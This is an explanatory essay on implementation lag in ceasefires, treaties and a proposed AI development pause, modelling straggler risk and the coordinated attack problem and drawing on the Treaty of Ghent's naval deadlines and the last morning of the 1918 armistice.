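# Implementation Lag in Ceasefires, Treaties and AI Pause Agreements

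## The steps between signing an agreement and the last actor stopping

Implementation lag is the time between the conclusion of an agreement and the moment the last actor it covers complies. Governments and armed groups conclude ceasefires, disarmament treaties and environmental bans away from the ships, trenches, factories and offices where people have to carry them out. Some of these people hear of the agreement late, some don't believe the news, and some need years to dismantle what they have built. Meanwhile, people can die in a war that has formally ended, and a side that has stopped may decide that the other is cheating.

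The same lag would affect an agreement to pause or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted such an agreement in some detail, and it would have to stop work in data centers in several countries. A developer that kept going for a few weeks after its rivals stopped might gain a lead over them. No such pause has happened yet, so the evidence on how long stopping takes comes from wars and older treaties.

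### What happens on paper

Lawyers distinguish several events that news reports often treat as one. *Signature* is when negotiators or leaders sign the text. *Ratification* is a state's later confirmation that it accepts the treaty, usually after a domestic vote. *Entry into force* is the date the agreement becomes legally binding on its parties. The *effective time* is the hour or date when a particular obligation, such as ceasing fire, begins to apply, which can be well after entry into force. *Notification* is the official delivery of the terms to the people who must carry them out.

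These events can be years apart for ordinary treaties. Delegates signed the Fourth Hague Convention, on the conduct of war on land, in October 1907. According to the treaty text at the National Security Archive (1907), ratification and its deposit came in 1909, and the convention entered into force in 1910.

Ceasefires are much faster. The Public International Law & Policy Group's *The Ceasefire Drafter's Handbook* (2013), a guide for negotiators that draws on more than 200 ceasefire agreements, reports that most take effect on signature. When the parties left a gap, it lasted from 24 hours to several months, and they used it to send out orders, move forces or bring in monitors. A few ceasefires start after a specified event instead of on a set date. Under one model clause in the handbook, based on Guatemala's 1996 agreement, the ceasefire starts only when the monitors are in place at full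 capacity, and the parties must maintain their existing halt in fighting until then.

Having an agreement take effect on signature is quickest for the leaders signing it, but it usually means that their forces will breach it. Unless orders went out beforehand, every distant unit is a *straggler* as soon as the agreement takes effect. A straggler is an actor that continues the prohibited activity after the effective time, whether from ignorance, disbelief, inability or refusal.

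### The slowest actor sets the lag

For a single actor, the lag has three parts. First the *stop order*, an instruction from a recognized authority to cease the activity, has to arrive. Then the actor has to believe that the order is genuine and accept that it applies. Then the actor has to stop physically, which takes a rifleman a second and the owner of a chemical weapons stockpile many years. Writing $r_i$, $b_i$ and $s_i$ for the three times, actor $i$ has a lag of

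$$L_i = r_i + b_i + s_i.$$

The lag of the whole agreement is the largest of these totals:

$$L = \max_i L_i.$$

The average lag can be badly misleading. If three garrisons stop fighting after two hours, three hours and nineteen days, their average lag is a little over six days, which is far from the actual lag of any of them. Fighting continues until the third garrison stops on the nineteenth day, and better radios for the first two would not end it sooner.

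Adding together the slowest delivery, the slowest acceptance and the slowest shutdown would also be wrong, because they may belong to different actors. A remote outpost that hears last may be able to stop at once, while a large plant next door to the ministry may hear first and finish last. If one actor refuses outright, its $b_i$ never ends, so the agreement's lag never ends either, however promptly the other actors stop.

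The more actors an agreement covers, the less likely they are to all stop on time. If an agreement covers 500 sites, and each independently has a 0.99 probability of stopping within a day, the expected number still operating after a day is 500 × 0.01 = 5. The chance that all 500 have stopped is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. With 69 sites and the same probability per site, the chance that all have stopped is about one half.

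For a 95% chance that all 500 sites have stopped, each site's probability $p$ of having stopped must satisfy $p^{500} = 0.95$, which gives $p \approx 0.9999$. The tolerable failure rate per site drops from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand.

| Chance that each site stops within a day | Expected stragglers out of 500 | Chance that all 500 have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 61% |
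| 0.9999 | 0.05 | 95% |

Waiting a second day is unlikely to stop 99% of the sites still running after the first. Those sites are disproportionately likely to be ones where the order got lost or the manager has decided to ignore it, and another day does little about either. If each of them did have a fresh 99% chance of stopping on the second day, the probability that any given site had stopped by the end of that day would be 0.9999.

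The example also assumes that sites fail independently, and they often won't. Suppose all 500 get their orders through one relay station, which fails with probability 0.01. The expected number of stragglers is still five, but there is a 99% chance that every site stops and a 1% chance that none does. If the orders instead go through ten regional headquarters with 50 sites each, and each headquarters passes them on with probability 0.99, the chance of complete compliance is about 90%, and any failure leaves at least 50 sites running.

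When actors' failures to stop are correlated, it is more likely that all of them stop, but the failures that do occur are larger. Correlation is therefore safer if a single straggler can wreck the agreement, as when one shell restarts a battle. It is more dangerous if the other side can absorb five stragglers but not 500. Someone can follow up with each of five scattered stragglers, whereas a failed relay calls for a second channel that doesn't share its weaknesses.

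### Why messages alone cannot guarantee that both sides stop together

In a war, an actor's lag often depends on the enemy as well as on the actor itself, because a commander may be willing to hold fire only if sure that the other side is doing the same. Computer scientists know an extreme version of this difficulty as the coordinated attack problem, which Gray introduced in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) used it to study what groups of people or machines can know through messages.

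Two divisions of an army sit on hilltops on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and if one attacks alone it loses. They have no plan in advance, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. On the night in question the messenger gets through every time, and this is what happens:

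1. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and B receives it.
2. A doesn't know that it arrived. B would not attack without it, so A cannot safely attack yet.
3. B sends back an acknowledgment, and A receives it. Now B doesn't know that the acknowledgment arrived, and B knows that A won't move without it.
4. A acknowledges the acknowledgment, and then A is the one in doubt about whether the last message got through.

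Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough for the generals to attack together. With no messages delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so zero is not enough. Suppose that $k$ messages are not enough but $k+1$ are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other general must attack whether or not it arrives. Then $k$ messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. So if a procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, neither general will ever attack.

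The generals lack *common knowledge*, which requires that both know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, each participant must come to know infinitely many new facts for a fact to become common knowledge.

The same argument applies to a ceasefire, although the stakes are different. A battalion that stops shooting an hour early usually survives, while a division that attacks alone is destroyed. Halpern and Moses remark that real generals can probably make do with less than perfect simultaneity. But giving up simultaneity alone doesn't help, because the proof also rules out any procedure guaranteeing that if one general attacks, the other will attack *eventually*. The generals do far better if they give up certainty instead. If each messenger independently has a 90% chance of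 getting through, A can send five and attack at dawn without waiting for a reply, with only a one in 100,000 chance of attacking alone.

A fixed effective time is the other practical answer, and an example from Halpern and Moses shows what it contributes. Two machines, R2 and D2, are joined by a link that never loses a message but delivers it either at once or after a delay $\epsilon$. R2 sends a message with no time written on it, and must wait $\epsilon$ to be sure that D2 has it. D2 can't tell whether the message was fast or slow, so each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another $\epsilon$, and they never reach common knowledge. If the delay were always exactly $\epsilon$, they would reach it after a single $\epsilon$, so the obstacle is uncertainty about the delay rather than its length.

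A shared clock removes that uncertainty. If both machines read the same clock, R2 can write the sending time into the message. Once the maximum delay $\epsilon$ has passed, both machines know that the message has arrived and that the other knows it too. Real clocks differ slightly, so if the difference can be as large as $\delta$, the machines have to wait until $\epsilon + \delta$ after the sending time.

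In a military version, if couriers always arrive within three days and officers' watches agree to within five minutes, an order dated noon on the 1st can take effect at 12:05 p.m. on the 4th. All the commanders will then stop within five minutes of each other, and each will know that the others are stopping too.

If a courier can fail to arrive, a fixed hour can't make it common knowledge that everyone has the order, even if all the clocks agree. At five o'clock everyone with a good watch knows the time, and knows that the others know it, but nobody can tell from a watch whether the enemy's forward battery got its orders. Halpern and Moses proved that unreliable messages can never make a fact common knowledge unless it would have become common knowledge with no messages at all. That suggests making silence mean "stop", as with permissions that lapse unless renewed, so that a lost message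 halts an activity that would otherwise have continued. A fixed hour also addresses only whether orders have been received, so it doesn't make a skeptical commander believe them or shut down a plant any faster.

### What the law expects of people who have not heard

A truce can take effect before everyone fighting has heard of it, and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel gave the classic answer to whether those who fight on in ignorance have done wrong. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he wrote that a truce binds the sovereigns who make it as soon as they conclude it, but binds their subjects only once they are notified. A captain who takes an enemy ship before he learns of the truce has committed no punishable offense, but his sovereign, who was already bound, must see that the ship is returned. Negotiators could also shorten the interval in advance by setting later deadlines for more distant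 seas, as the Treaty of Ghent did in 1814.

Under Articles 36 to 41 of the regulations attached to the Fourth Hague Convention, an armistice suspends military operations by mutual agreement. If it has no set duration, either side may resume fighting at any time after giving the agreed warning. An armistice can be general, covering the belligerents' operations everywhere, or local, covering only certain forces within a fixed radius. The parties also settle in its terms what dealings they may have with the inhabitants of the theatre of war, and what dealings the inhabitants of the two sides may have with each other.

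Article 38 bears most directly on lag. It requires the parties to notify the competent authorities and the troops of the armistice "officially and in good time", and hostilities stop either immediately after notification or on a fixed date. Under the first option, a unit that hasn't been notified can keep fighting without breaching the armistice, but units stop at different times, so a battalion that has heard may face one that hasn't. A fixed date gives every unit the same deadline, but any unit that the order hasn't reached by then violates the armistice without knowing it.

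Under Article 40, a serious violation by one party entitles the other to denounce the armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting immediately. Under Article 41, a violation by private persons acting on their own initiative entitles the injured side only to demand punishment of the offenders or, if necessary, compensation.

The distinction is sensible, since it keeps one private person with a rifle from legally restarting a war, but many stragglers fit neither article well. For example, an artillery battery might fire an hour late because somebody cut its telephone line. Its crew are soldiers under command, so they are hardly private persons acting on their own initiative, but no government chose to break the armistice. The side under fire has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether this is a serious violation, and it can't tell from the shelling why the battery fired.

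### What modern drafters recommend

UN DPPA's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), from the United Nations department that supports peace negotiations, aims to reduce that problem before a ceasefire takes effect. It recommends that an agreement state the date and time it takes effect, the area it covers, and the activities it forbids and permits. It also recommends listing those activities together in a code of conduct, which the parties promise to share up and down their chains of command and with local officials and communities. Publishing the code lets civilians know what behavior to expect and, in some cases, help with monitoring.

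Much of the advice concerns the second part of an actor's lag, the time taken to understand and accept the order. Many of the people who must obey a ceasefire took no part in negotiating it. UN DPPA therefore advises plain language, a single authoritative version with verified translations, and definitions of technical terms, because a commander who misreads an ambiguous clause can restart the fighting. It also warns that distributing the text late can damage the agreement's credibility, and suggests social media as a fast way to reach people. Social media does seem fast, but a post is easier to fake than an order sent through the usual channel, so a careful officer may wait for the order anyway.

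A model clause from the Public International Law & Policy Group, which draws on the 1999 Lomé Agreement in Sierra Leone, requires the parties to give all their forces the terms, with written orders to comply, within a set number of days. Another clause has each party guarantee that it fully controls the forces it names, so that it can't disown them after a breach.

The first of these clauses has a weakness, because it counts the days from *entry into force*. If drafters combine it with the handbook's option of immediate effect on signature, units may lawfully remain without orders for several days after the obligation to stop has begun. Drafters who want the orders to arrive first need to count backward from the time the ceasefire takes effect.

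According to UN DPPA guidance, some agreements set an interim period between signature and activation, in which the parties prepare and set up the bodies that will oversee the ceasefire. A table attached to the agreement can list each task, who is responsible for it, the deadline and the source of funding. Complaints may spike after signing, and even minor infractions can escalate quickly, so UN DPPA recommends agreeing beforehand on how to handle disputes.

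Fighting may continue during the interim period, and UN DPPA cautions that a long delay before implementation can undermine trust in the whole peace process. UN DPPA also observes that parties are often optimistic about how long the preparatory work will take, and it advises mediators to press them for realistic estimates or to include a way of adjusting unworkable deadlines. The Public International Law & Policy Group's model clause on timing lets the parties agree to postpone the start, up to a maximum number of days that they write into the text.

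## The Treaty of Ghent, 1814–15: deadlines set by distance

The United States and Britain negotiated the end of the War of 1812 in Ghent, in what is now Belgium, an ocean away from nearly all the fighting. A letter took weeks to cross the Atlantic by sailing ship and months to reach Java, so most of the implementation lag was the time news took to travel. The negotiators expected this delay and wrote a timetable for it into the treaty.

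### From Ghent to Washington and back

The negotiators signed on 24 December 1814. They made three originals in case one was lost on the voyage. Britain ratified within a week. Hickey (2006), in *Leading Myths of the War of 1812*, gives the date as 27 December, while Hunter Miller's edition of *The Treaty of Ghent* (1931) dates the British document to 31 December.

The British sloop of war *Favorite* took the treaty to America, along with a British diplomat who carried his government's ratification. Poor weather slowed the ship, according to the American Battlefield Trust's *The Treaty of Ghent*. On 10 February, the day before it arrived, James Monroe, who was both secretary of state and secretary of war, was still planning for the war to continue. A letter of his, reproduced by Indiana University Libraries, discusses another invasion of Canada.

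| Date | Event | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 24 December 1814 | Negotiators sign at Ghent | 0 |
| 27 or 31 December | Britain ratifies | 3 or 7 |
| 11 February 1815 | *Favorite* reaches New York | 49 |
| 14 February | The treaty reaches Washington | 52 |
| 15 February | President Madison sends it to the Senate | 53 |
| 16 February | The Senate consents | 54 |
| 17 February | The two sides exchange ratifications | 55 |
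| 13 March | News of the American ratification reaches London | 79 |

The London Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, reported that the exchange took place at eleven o'clock at night on 17 February. Getting the treaty from Ghent to New York took 49 of the 55 days, and the American government needed only six more. Historians disagree on whether Madison ratified it on the 16th or the 17th. The difference does not affect any case below, and all the day counts run from the 17th.

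### Whether the Battle of New Orleans came after the war

On 8 January 1815, 15 days after the signing, a British army attacked Andrew Jackson's fortified line outside New Orleans. The British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. Nearly 300 died, including their commander, General Edward Pakenham. Jackson's force lost fewer than 100.

Neither army breached the treaty by fighting at New Orleans, because under Article 1 hostilities were to stop "as soon as this Treaty shall have been ratified by both parties", and that happened 40 days after the battle. Many accounts nevertheless treat the deaths there as a tragic mistake in a war that had already ended. A 2022 post by the National Constitution Center has the treaty officially ending the war on 24 December, and the National Archives' *Treaty of Ghent (1814)* also places the battle after the official peace.

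Britain had insisted on the delay. According to Hickey, European states normally stopped fighting when they signed a peace, but on three occasions, in 1794, 1803 and 1806, the United States had tried to renegotiate a treaty after its agents had signed it. If Britain stopped fighting and the Senate then demanded changes, Britain would have had to accept them or resume the war. The National Park Service's *The Treaty of Ghent* explains that the British diplomat aboard *Favorite* therefore had instructions to halt hostilities only if the Americans ratified without changes.

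Both sides agreed to start the timetable once each had ratified the treaty without alteration, rather than when they exchanged ratifications. The American negotiators had warned in a letter home on 25 December that the British ratification might be lost at sea. Under the agreed rule, such a loss would not prolong the war.

Making the peace effective on signature would not have saved anyone at New Orleans, because no ship could have brought the news in the 15 days before the battle. Under those terms, the popular story that the battle was fought after the war ended would have been true. With telegraph lines joining Ghent, London, Washington and New Orleans, the same six days of American procedure could have ended by 31 December, leaving a week to call off the attack.

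Fighting on the Gulf coast continued after the Battle of New Orleans. British troops took Fort Bowyer, at the mouth of Mobile Bay, on 12 February and heard of the treaty the next day, according to America's Best History's *More War of 1812 Timeline*. They could not keep the fort, because Article 1 required each side to return almost all the territory it had taken, including places captured after the signing. The same rule would have applied to New Orleans if the British had captured it. The National Park Service thinks Britain kept attacking anyway to press the Americans to agree to peace.

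### How Article 2 worked

Article 2 required both governments, immediately after ratification, to send orders to stop fighting. Those orders would reach some ships late, and a navy or privateer that captured an enemy ship in wartime could normally keep it as a prize. "To prevent all causes of complaint", the treaty set a number of days for each part of the sea, and captors had to return any ship they took after that period, along with its cargo.

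| Where the capture took place | Days allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Off North America, from 23° to 50° north and as far east as 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| The rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| The South Atlantic, down to the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
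| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| Everywhere else in the world | 120 | 17 June |

Such schedules were already standard. When Britain and France signed preliminary articles of peace in January 1783, they allowed 12 days in the English Channel and the North Seas, one month as far as the Canary Islands, two months from there to the equator, and five months in the rest of the world. A parallel declaration applied those terms to the United States. Britain and France used the same four periods in their preliminary peace of October 1801.

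The negotiators at Ghent adapted the older schedule of deadlines to a treaty that would become final in Washington. News of the peace would now spread from America, so the 12-day deadline moved from the Channel to the American coast, and the Channel's deadline became 30 days. The longest deadline fell from five months to 120 days.

Some of these estimates were good. Officers in the British squadron off Georgia had official word on 25 February, eight days after ratification and four days before the deadline. News of ratification reached London in 24 days, within the limit of 30. In the East Indies the schedule was too optimistic. According to the USS Constitution Museum (2015), a British vessel leaving Java at the end of June had only just received official confirmation of the peace, more than four months after ratification. The limit there was 90 days because Java lies south of the equator,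 while ports in India, north of the equator, had 120. The treaty set these limits by latitude, which was easy to measure and specify but a crude guide to how long a letter would take.

### The rule applied to captures in 1815

Captain Charles Stewart had taken the American frigate *Constitution* out of Boston a week before the negotiators signed the treaty. On 20 February, about 180 nautical miles from Madeira, he met and captured two smaller British warships, *Cyane* and *Levant*. Theodore Roosevelt's *Concluding Operations*, a chapter of his history of the naval war, records 19 British dead and 42 wounded, several of them mortally. Six Americans died. The treaty had been in force for three days, but captures in those waters remained valid for 30, so both ships were lawful prizes.

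*Cyane* reached the United States on 10 April. The 30 days had run out by then, but only the date of capture counted, so the US Navy kept her. Three British frigates chased *Levant* into Porto Praya, in the Cape Verde Islands, and retook her there on 11 March. This was day 22, so the British could keep her too. Firing on a ship at anchor there violated Portugal's neutrality, since the islands were Portuguese, but Article 2 did not address that. Stewart learned of the peace at Puerto Rico and was back in New York in mid-May.

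The American sloop *Hornet* left New York on 22 January, nearly three weeks before the treaty arrived. On 23 March, off Tristan da Cunha, a remote island group in the South Atlantic, Captain James Biddle fought the British brig *Penguin* and forced her to surrender in 22 minutes. Fourteen of *Penguin*'s crew and two of Biddle's men died. The islands lie at about 37° south, a little below the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope, so the 90-day limit applied there instead of the 60-day one. The capture was lawful under either limit because it took place on day 34. *Penguin* was too badly damaged to sail home, so Biddle removed her stores and destroyed her.

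In late April, the much larger British warship *Cornwallis* chased *Hornet* for almost two days south-east of Africa. Biddle escaped by throwing overboard nearly everything he could move, including all his guns but one. The chase took place about ten weeks after ratification, but capturing *Hornet* would still have been lawful, and Britain would have owed the United States nothing.

### *Peacock* and *Nautilus*

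The last naval action of the war took place on 30 June 1815 in the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra. Master Commandant Lewis Warrington had sailed from New York in the American sloop *Peacock*. He was flying British colors when he met *Nautilus*, a brig of the East India Company, the British trading company that governed much of India. Her commander, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, sent a boat across with news of the peace, but Warrington took the boat's crew prisoner.

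Warrington maintained that Bartlett, the British purser from the boat, never mentioned peace, but Bartlett swore that he had. As the ships closed, Boyce called across to ask whether Warrington knew that the war was over. Warrington later wrote that he thought this was a trick to let *Nautilus* escape to the protection of a nearby fort's guns. He ordered Boyce to lower his flag, Boyce refused, and *Peacock* opened fire. By Roosevelt's count, seven men on *Nautilus* died and eight more were wounded. Boyce lost a leg. *Peacock* had no casualties.

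The strait is about six degrees south of the equator, so the 90-day limit applied. It had expired on 18 May, 43 days earlier. Even the 120-day limit had expired 13 days earlier. Warrington gave *Nautilus* back the next day, as the treaty required. An American court of inquiry later cleared him, and the East India Company gave Boyce a pension.

In this case the news had arrived, and the remaining delay was in believing it. Warrington had some reason for doubt, because he had heard it only from the enemy, who had a motive to make it up, and he was himself sailing under a false flag. But he could have checked. Roosevelt, who generally admired American captains, could not believe that Bartlett had kept quiet about the peace. He pointed out that Warrington had more than twice his opponent's strength and could have held *Nautilus* at close range while he looked into the report. The USS Constitution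 Museum is harsher, and says that Warrington was determined to fight.

*Nautilus* was returned to her owners, but Warrington burned two of the three merchant ships he had taken in the same strait on 13, 21 and 29 June, all after the time limit. He used the third to send the crews to Batavia, now Jakarta. Article 2 provided only for restoring captured vessels and goods, and had no rule for destroyed ships.

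### What the schedule achieved

The main benefit was that either government could settle most disputes from a ship's log, because a date and a position were enough to decide who owned a prize. Nobody had to prove what a captain had known on the day. Stewart and Biddle committed no offense by fighting without knowing of the peace, and their government owed nothing for the ships they took. Owners could also plan, since a merchant with a ship off Virginia knew that the treaty entitled him to get it back if anyone seized it from 2 March onward.

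The schedule did not stop the fighting any sooner. Warrington had left New York before the treaty arrived and did not know about the 18 May deadline. For captains like him, Article 2 could only deal with the consequences afterward. On 26 February the American privateer *Chasseur* captured the British schooner *St. Lawrence* near Havana, again within the time limit, and 11 men died. This battle and the three above killed at least 59 men at sea after both governments had ratified the treaty, 52 of them in captures that the treaty let stand.

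The schedule also did not settle what a captain should do if he heard of the peace before the limit expired. Under the 1801 schedule, a French privateer captured the British ship *Swineherd*, which carried a printed copy of the king's proclamation of peace. A French court upheld the capture because the privateer had received no official notice from the French government. That reasoning gives captains an incentive to disregard news of peace from the enemy until the limit expires.

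Official notice didn't always prevent attacks either. In mid-March the British warship *Erebus* fired on an American gunboat off Georgia, about two weeks after the 12-day limit had passed there. The British captain had received official notice of the peace three weeks earlier. The gunboat was carrying dispatches to his own admiral, and its commander, who also knew of the peace, had made no effort to avoid the *Erebus*. Nobody was hurt, and the captain apologized and let the gunboat go.

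### The Native nations

The treaty gave no such timetable for fighting on land. Native nations had fought on both sides, and several were still at war with the United States, but none took part in the talks at Ghent or signed the treaty. Under Article 9, each government promised to end its hostilities with them immediately after ratification and to restore the possessions and rights they had held in 1811. The promise applied only if a nation agreed to stop fighting once notified of the ratification.

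Some combatants had not agreed to any peace. On 24 May 1815, more than three months after ratification, Sauk fighters under Black Hawk fought American rangers near Fort Howard, north of St. Louis, in the Battle of the Sink Hole. The rangers' captain, Peter Craig, was killed. Black Hawk's band of the Sauk did not make peace with the United States until 13 May 1816, nearly 15 months after the United States and Britain ended their war.

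The promise to restore land fared worse than the promise to restore ships. In a treaty of August 1814, the United States had made the Creek nation give up more than 20 million acres in what are now Alabama and Georgia. Article 9 of the Treaty of Ghent seemed to require their return. The American government kept the land, arguing that the article did not apply because the August treaty had already ended its war with the Creek. Britain, the only other party to the Treaty of Ghent, did not force it to comply.

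## The armistices of 1918: fighting until the appointed hour

In the autumn of 1918 a telegram could cross Europe in well under an hour, so distance no longer explained most of the delay in ending a war. The Allies signed four armistices with Germany and its partners, and all four took effect some time after they were signed.

| Armistice with | Signed | Took effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 29 September, 10:50 p.m. | 30 September, noon | About 13 hours |
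| The Ottoman Empire | 30 October | 31 October, noon | Overnight |
| Austria-Hungary | 3 November | 4 November, 3 p.m. | About 24 hours |
| Germany | 11 November, 5:10 a.m. | 11 November, 11 a.m. | Just under 6 hours |

### The last morning on the Western Front

German delegates crossed the French lines on the evening of 7 November to meet Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander-in-chief. Foch gave them his terms and 72 hours to accept. Matthias Erzberger, who led the delegation, begged him to stop the fighting that day. An average of 2,250 soldiers were dying on the Western Front each day, according to Joseph Persico (2005) on HistoryNet. Foch refused, and on 9 November he ordered his armies to keep up the pressure until a ceasefire took effect.

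| Time on 11 November | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4 a.m. | US Marines reach a pontoon bridge over the river Meuse and cross under fire |
| 5:10 a.m. | The delegates sign, and backdate the armistice to 5 a.m. |
| 6 a.m. | General John Pershing, the American commander, receives official word |
| 9:30 a.m. | The American 313th Regiment attacks through fog |
| 10:20 a.m. | Troops of the American 81st Division receive an order to advance at once |
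| 10:44 a.m. | A runner brings news of the armistice to the 313th's parent brigade |
| 10:45 a.m. | Augustin Trébuchon, the last French soldier to die in the war, is shot |
| 10:59 a.m. | Henry Gunther of the 313th, the last American, dies charging a machine gun |
| 11 a.m. | The ceasefire takes effect |

The Allies chose 11 a.m. so that the news could reach the troops, according to the History of Government blog's *The war that did not end at 11am on 11 November* (2018), by British Foreign Office historians. News of the signature crossed Europe within the hour, but it took much longer to travel the last few miles because runners had to carry it to forward units on foot. The 313th's brigade got the news 5 hours and 34 minutes after the signature, and its commander still had to send more runners to his regiments.

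Pershing's headquarters told its generals that the armistice would begin at 11 a.m. but gave no instructions for the hours before then, so attacks already planned for that morning went ahead unless someone chose to cancel them.

### Who attacked and who waited

A brigade commander in the American 32nd Division telephoned Major General William Haan, the division's commander, for permission to attack and straighten a dent in the line. Haan replied that he would not throw away lives on the last morning to tidy up a map. His division launched no attacks and lost men only to artillery fire.

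Major General William Wright of the 89th Division sent a brigade to take the town of Stenay. He explained that his men had gone a long time without proper bathing facilities and that the Germans would otherwise keep the town's baths. His division suffered 365 casualties in the final hours, including 61 dead. Brigadier General William Nicholson, whose brigade included the 313th, heard news of the armistice at 10:44 and ordered "absolutely no let-up" before 11.

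Some officers tried to stop fighting early, but their superiors refused. In the 81st Division, a regimental commander told his men to take cover for the last hours, and a superior overruled him. The division reported 461 casualties that morning. Brigadier General John Sherburne, an artillery commander in the 92nd Division, telephoned divisional, corps and army headquarters to ask whether they could call off an attack. All three told him the order stood.

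Other armies attacked too. The commander of one French regiment received orders at the same time to attack at 9 a.m. and to cease fire at 11. Canadian troops finished capturing Mons, where the British had begun a long retreat in 1914. The Independent's *For tens of thousands of soldiers, the First World War didn't end* reports a suspicion that the motive was largely symbolic, and puts the number of killed and injured at 280 over three days.

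Pershing had opposed any armistice short of unconditional surrender. He told Congress that Germany might have been asking for talks merely to gain time, and that nobody could know when the two sides would sign. Persico calls this claim of ignorance disingenuous because Pershing knew of Foch's deadline, but that deadline was for Germany's answer, which could have been no. Pershing's reasons for continuing to fight are fairly good for 9 and 10 November, but they don't explain the five hours of fighting after 6 a.m. on the 11th, when he knew that Germany had signed.

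The Allies did not need to capture the ground either, because the armistice gave Germany 15 days to leave the land it had occupied in France and Belgium. Wright's men could have walked into Stenay that month and used its baths. Sherburne thought the incentive to attack was personal. He testified that the army judged divisions by how much ground they gained and that officers lived in fear of the general staff. He admitted that he himself would rather have died than be demoted.

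### How many casualties

The usual estimate for 11 November is nearly 11,000 dead, wounded and missing on all sides. The History of Government blog and Persico both give this figure, but the blog recommends Persico's book, so the two are probably not independent. Persico puts casualties at about 3,560 American, 2,400 British Empire, 1,170 French and 4,120 German. These add up to 11,250, slightly more than his total.

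The American figure is the best documented but still uncertain. The US Army counted 268 killed and 2,769 seriously wounded between midnight and 11 a.m., but it left out divisions serving with the British and French. It also recorded no deaths in the 28th Division, although the commander of one of its brigades reported 191 killed and wounded. Persico raises the totals to 320 killed and more than 3,240 seriously wounded. The French figure may be too low. The French army was embarrassed to have sent men into battle after the armistice was signed, and it dated Trébuchon's death a day early.

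A ceasefire at signing would have prevented only some of these casualties. The American count starts at midnight, five hours before the signing. The crossings of the Meuse caused more than 1,100 casualties, and the Marines had begun theirs by about 4 a.m. Persico estimates that accepting Erzberger's plea on 8 November would have saved about 6,600 lives. That is close to three days of deaths at the average rate, so it is a rough extrapolation.

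### What Congress found

Families wrote to members of Congress asking why the attacks had gone ahead, and the House of Representatives gave the question to a subcommittee that was already examining war spending. Its chairman, the Republican Royal Johnson, had served in Gunther's regiment. The subcommittee's lawyer asked senior commanders when they had heard of the armistice, what orders they had, and whether they had kept fighting and why.

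Fox Conner, Pershing's chief of operations, conceded that an order to stop as soon as possible would not have endangered American forces, but he still thought it would have been wrong to issue one. Lieutenant General Hunter Liggett, who had led the First Army, said he would not have halted early if he had been commanding a division.

Johnson's draft report found that "needless slaughter" had taken place. Henry Flood, the subcommittee's only Democrat, accused the Republicans of looking for something to criticize in the conduct of the war. According to Persico, Johnson gave way on 3 March 1920 and removed the charge.

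The criticism seems to have resurfaced. According to a press report of 5 June in Utah Digital Newspapers, apparently from the same year, Johnson and another Republican published a preliminary report alleging a "useless and criminal" waste of life. The full committee had not accepted the report, and Flood said the committee had rejected it. Congress ultimately held nobody responsible.

### The case for a delay, and the case against

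An announced deadline gives orders time to arrive, but both sides then know how long they have left to do what the agreement will forbid. A gun crew has little reason to save shells it can't fire after 11 o'clock, and a general who wants a town has to take it by then. Sherburne compared the officers to a child who knows he will lose a toy in a day or two and wants to use it as much as he can. Companies that stockpile chips before an export control begins have the same incentive.

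The last hours of fighting on the Italian front had military value. The Austrian negotiator, General Viktor Weber, asked Italy to stop fighting at once. His Italian counterpart, Pietro Badoglio, refused and threatened to break off the talks. By the time the armistice took effect, Italian forces had reached Trento and Udine, landed at Trieste and taken about 380,000 prisoners in the closing stage of the campaign. Austria-Hungary had to give up Trento and Trieste under the armistice anyway, but it could not get back the captured soldiers, some 30,000 of whom died in captivity.

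The argument for a delay of some hours is that with a shorter one, many units would have kept fighting after the ceasefire began because they hadn't heard about it. Nicholson's brigade got the news 16 minutes before the ceasefire took effect. If it had taken effect at the signature, his men would have violated it for more than five and a half hours before they heard, and the Germans facing them could not have told whether the Americans were doing so knowingly.

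The argument against delaying a ceasefire is that each extra hour helps only the units that have not yet heard, while giving all the others another hour in which to attack. When Oscar Bland, a Republican on the subcommittee, questioned Conner, he suggested that the order could have told units to stop fighting as soon as practicable, and by 11 a.m. at the latest. In the terms of the Hague regulations, this would have combined a halt on notification with a halt on a fixed date.

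Bland's order would probably have saved many lives. Sherburne had a working telephone line to the headquarters that could have canceled his division's attack. A unit that stops attacking can still defend itself, so units could have stopped at different times without much danger. The Germans were retreating, had just agreed to hand over 5,000 guns and 25,000 machine guns, and could hardly have rebuilt their army before 11 o'clock. The machine gunners who killed Gunther had already ceased fire and tried to wave him back before they shot him.

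### Lettow-Vorbeck: a force that had not heard

General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck led the German troops in East Africa, where he had evaded larger Allied armies for four years. A telegram from Europe to East Africa took between a couple of hours and a day, but no telegraph line reached his scattered, moving force. According to the History of Government blog, the British General Staff in London telegraphed its forces in the region on 10 November, the day before the armistice, to ask how to get a message to him most quickly and whether a dispatch rider could make the journey.

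The two sides fought again on 12 November, the day after the armistice, because Lettow-Vorbeck had not yet heard about it. Once he had, a truce followed and he obeyed the instructions he received. He formally surrendered on 25 November at Abercorn, in what is now Zambia. The 14 days between the armistice and the surrender therefore overstate how long he kept fighting.

### Fakhri Pasha: a commander who refused

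The Ottoman general Fakhri Pasha held Medina, in western Arabia, against Arab forces allied with Britain. On 10 November, 11 days after the Ottoman armistice, he received a wireless message from the minister of war ordering him to surrender to the nearest Allied commander. He replied that he doubted it was authentic, according to the Arab Bulletin, a British intelligence publication from Cairo. His doubt was reasonable at first, because the message was not in code and the letter confirming it came from a British officer. Some Japanese soldiers doubted their orders in 1945 for similar reasons.

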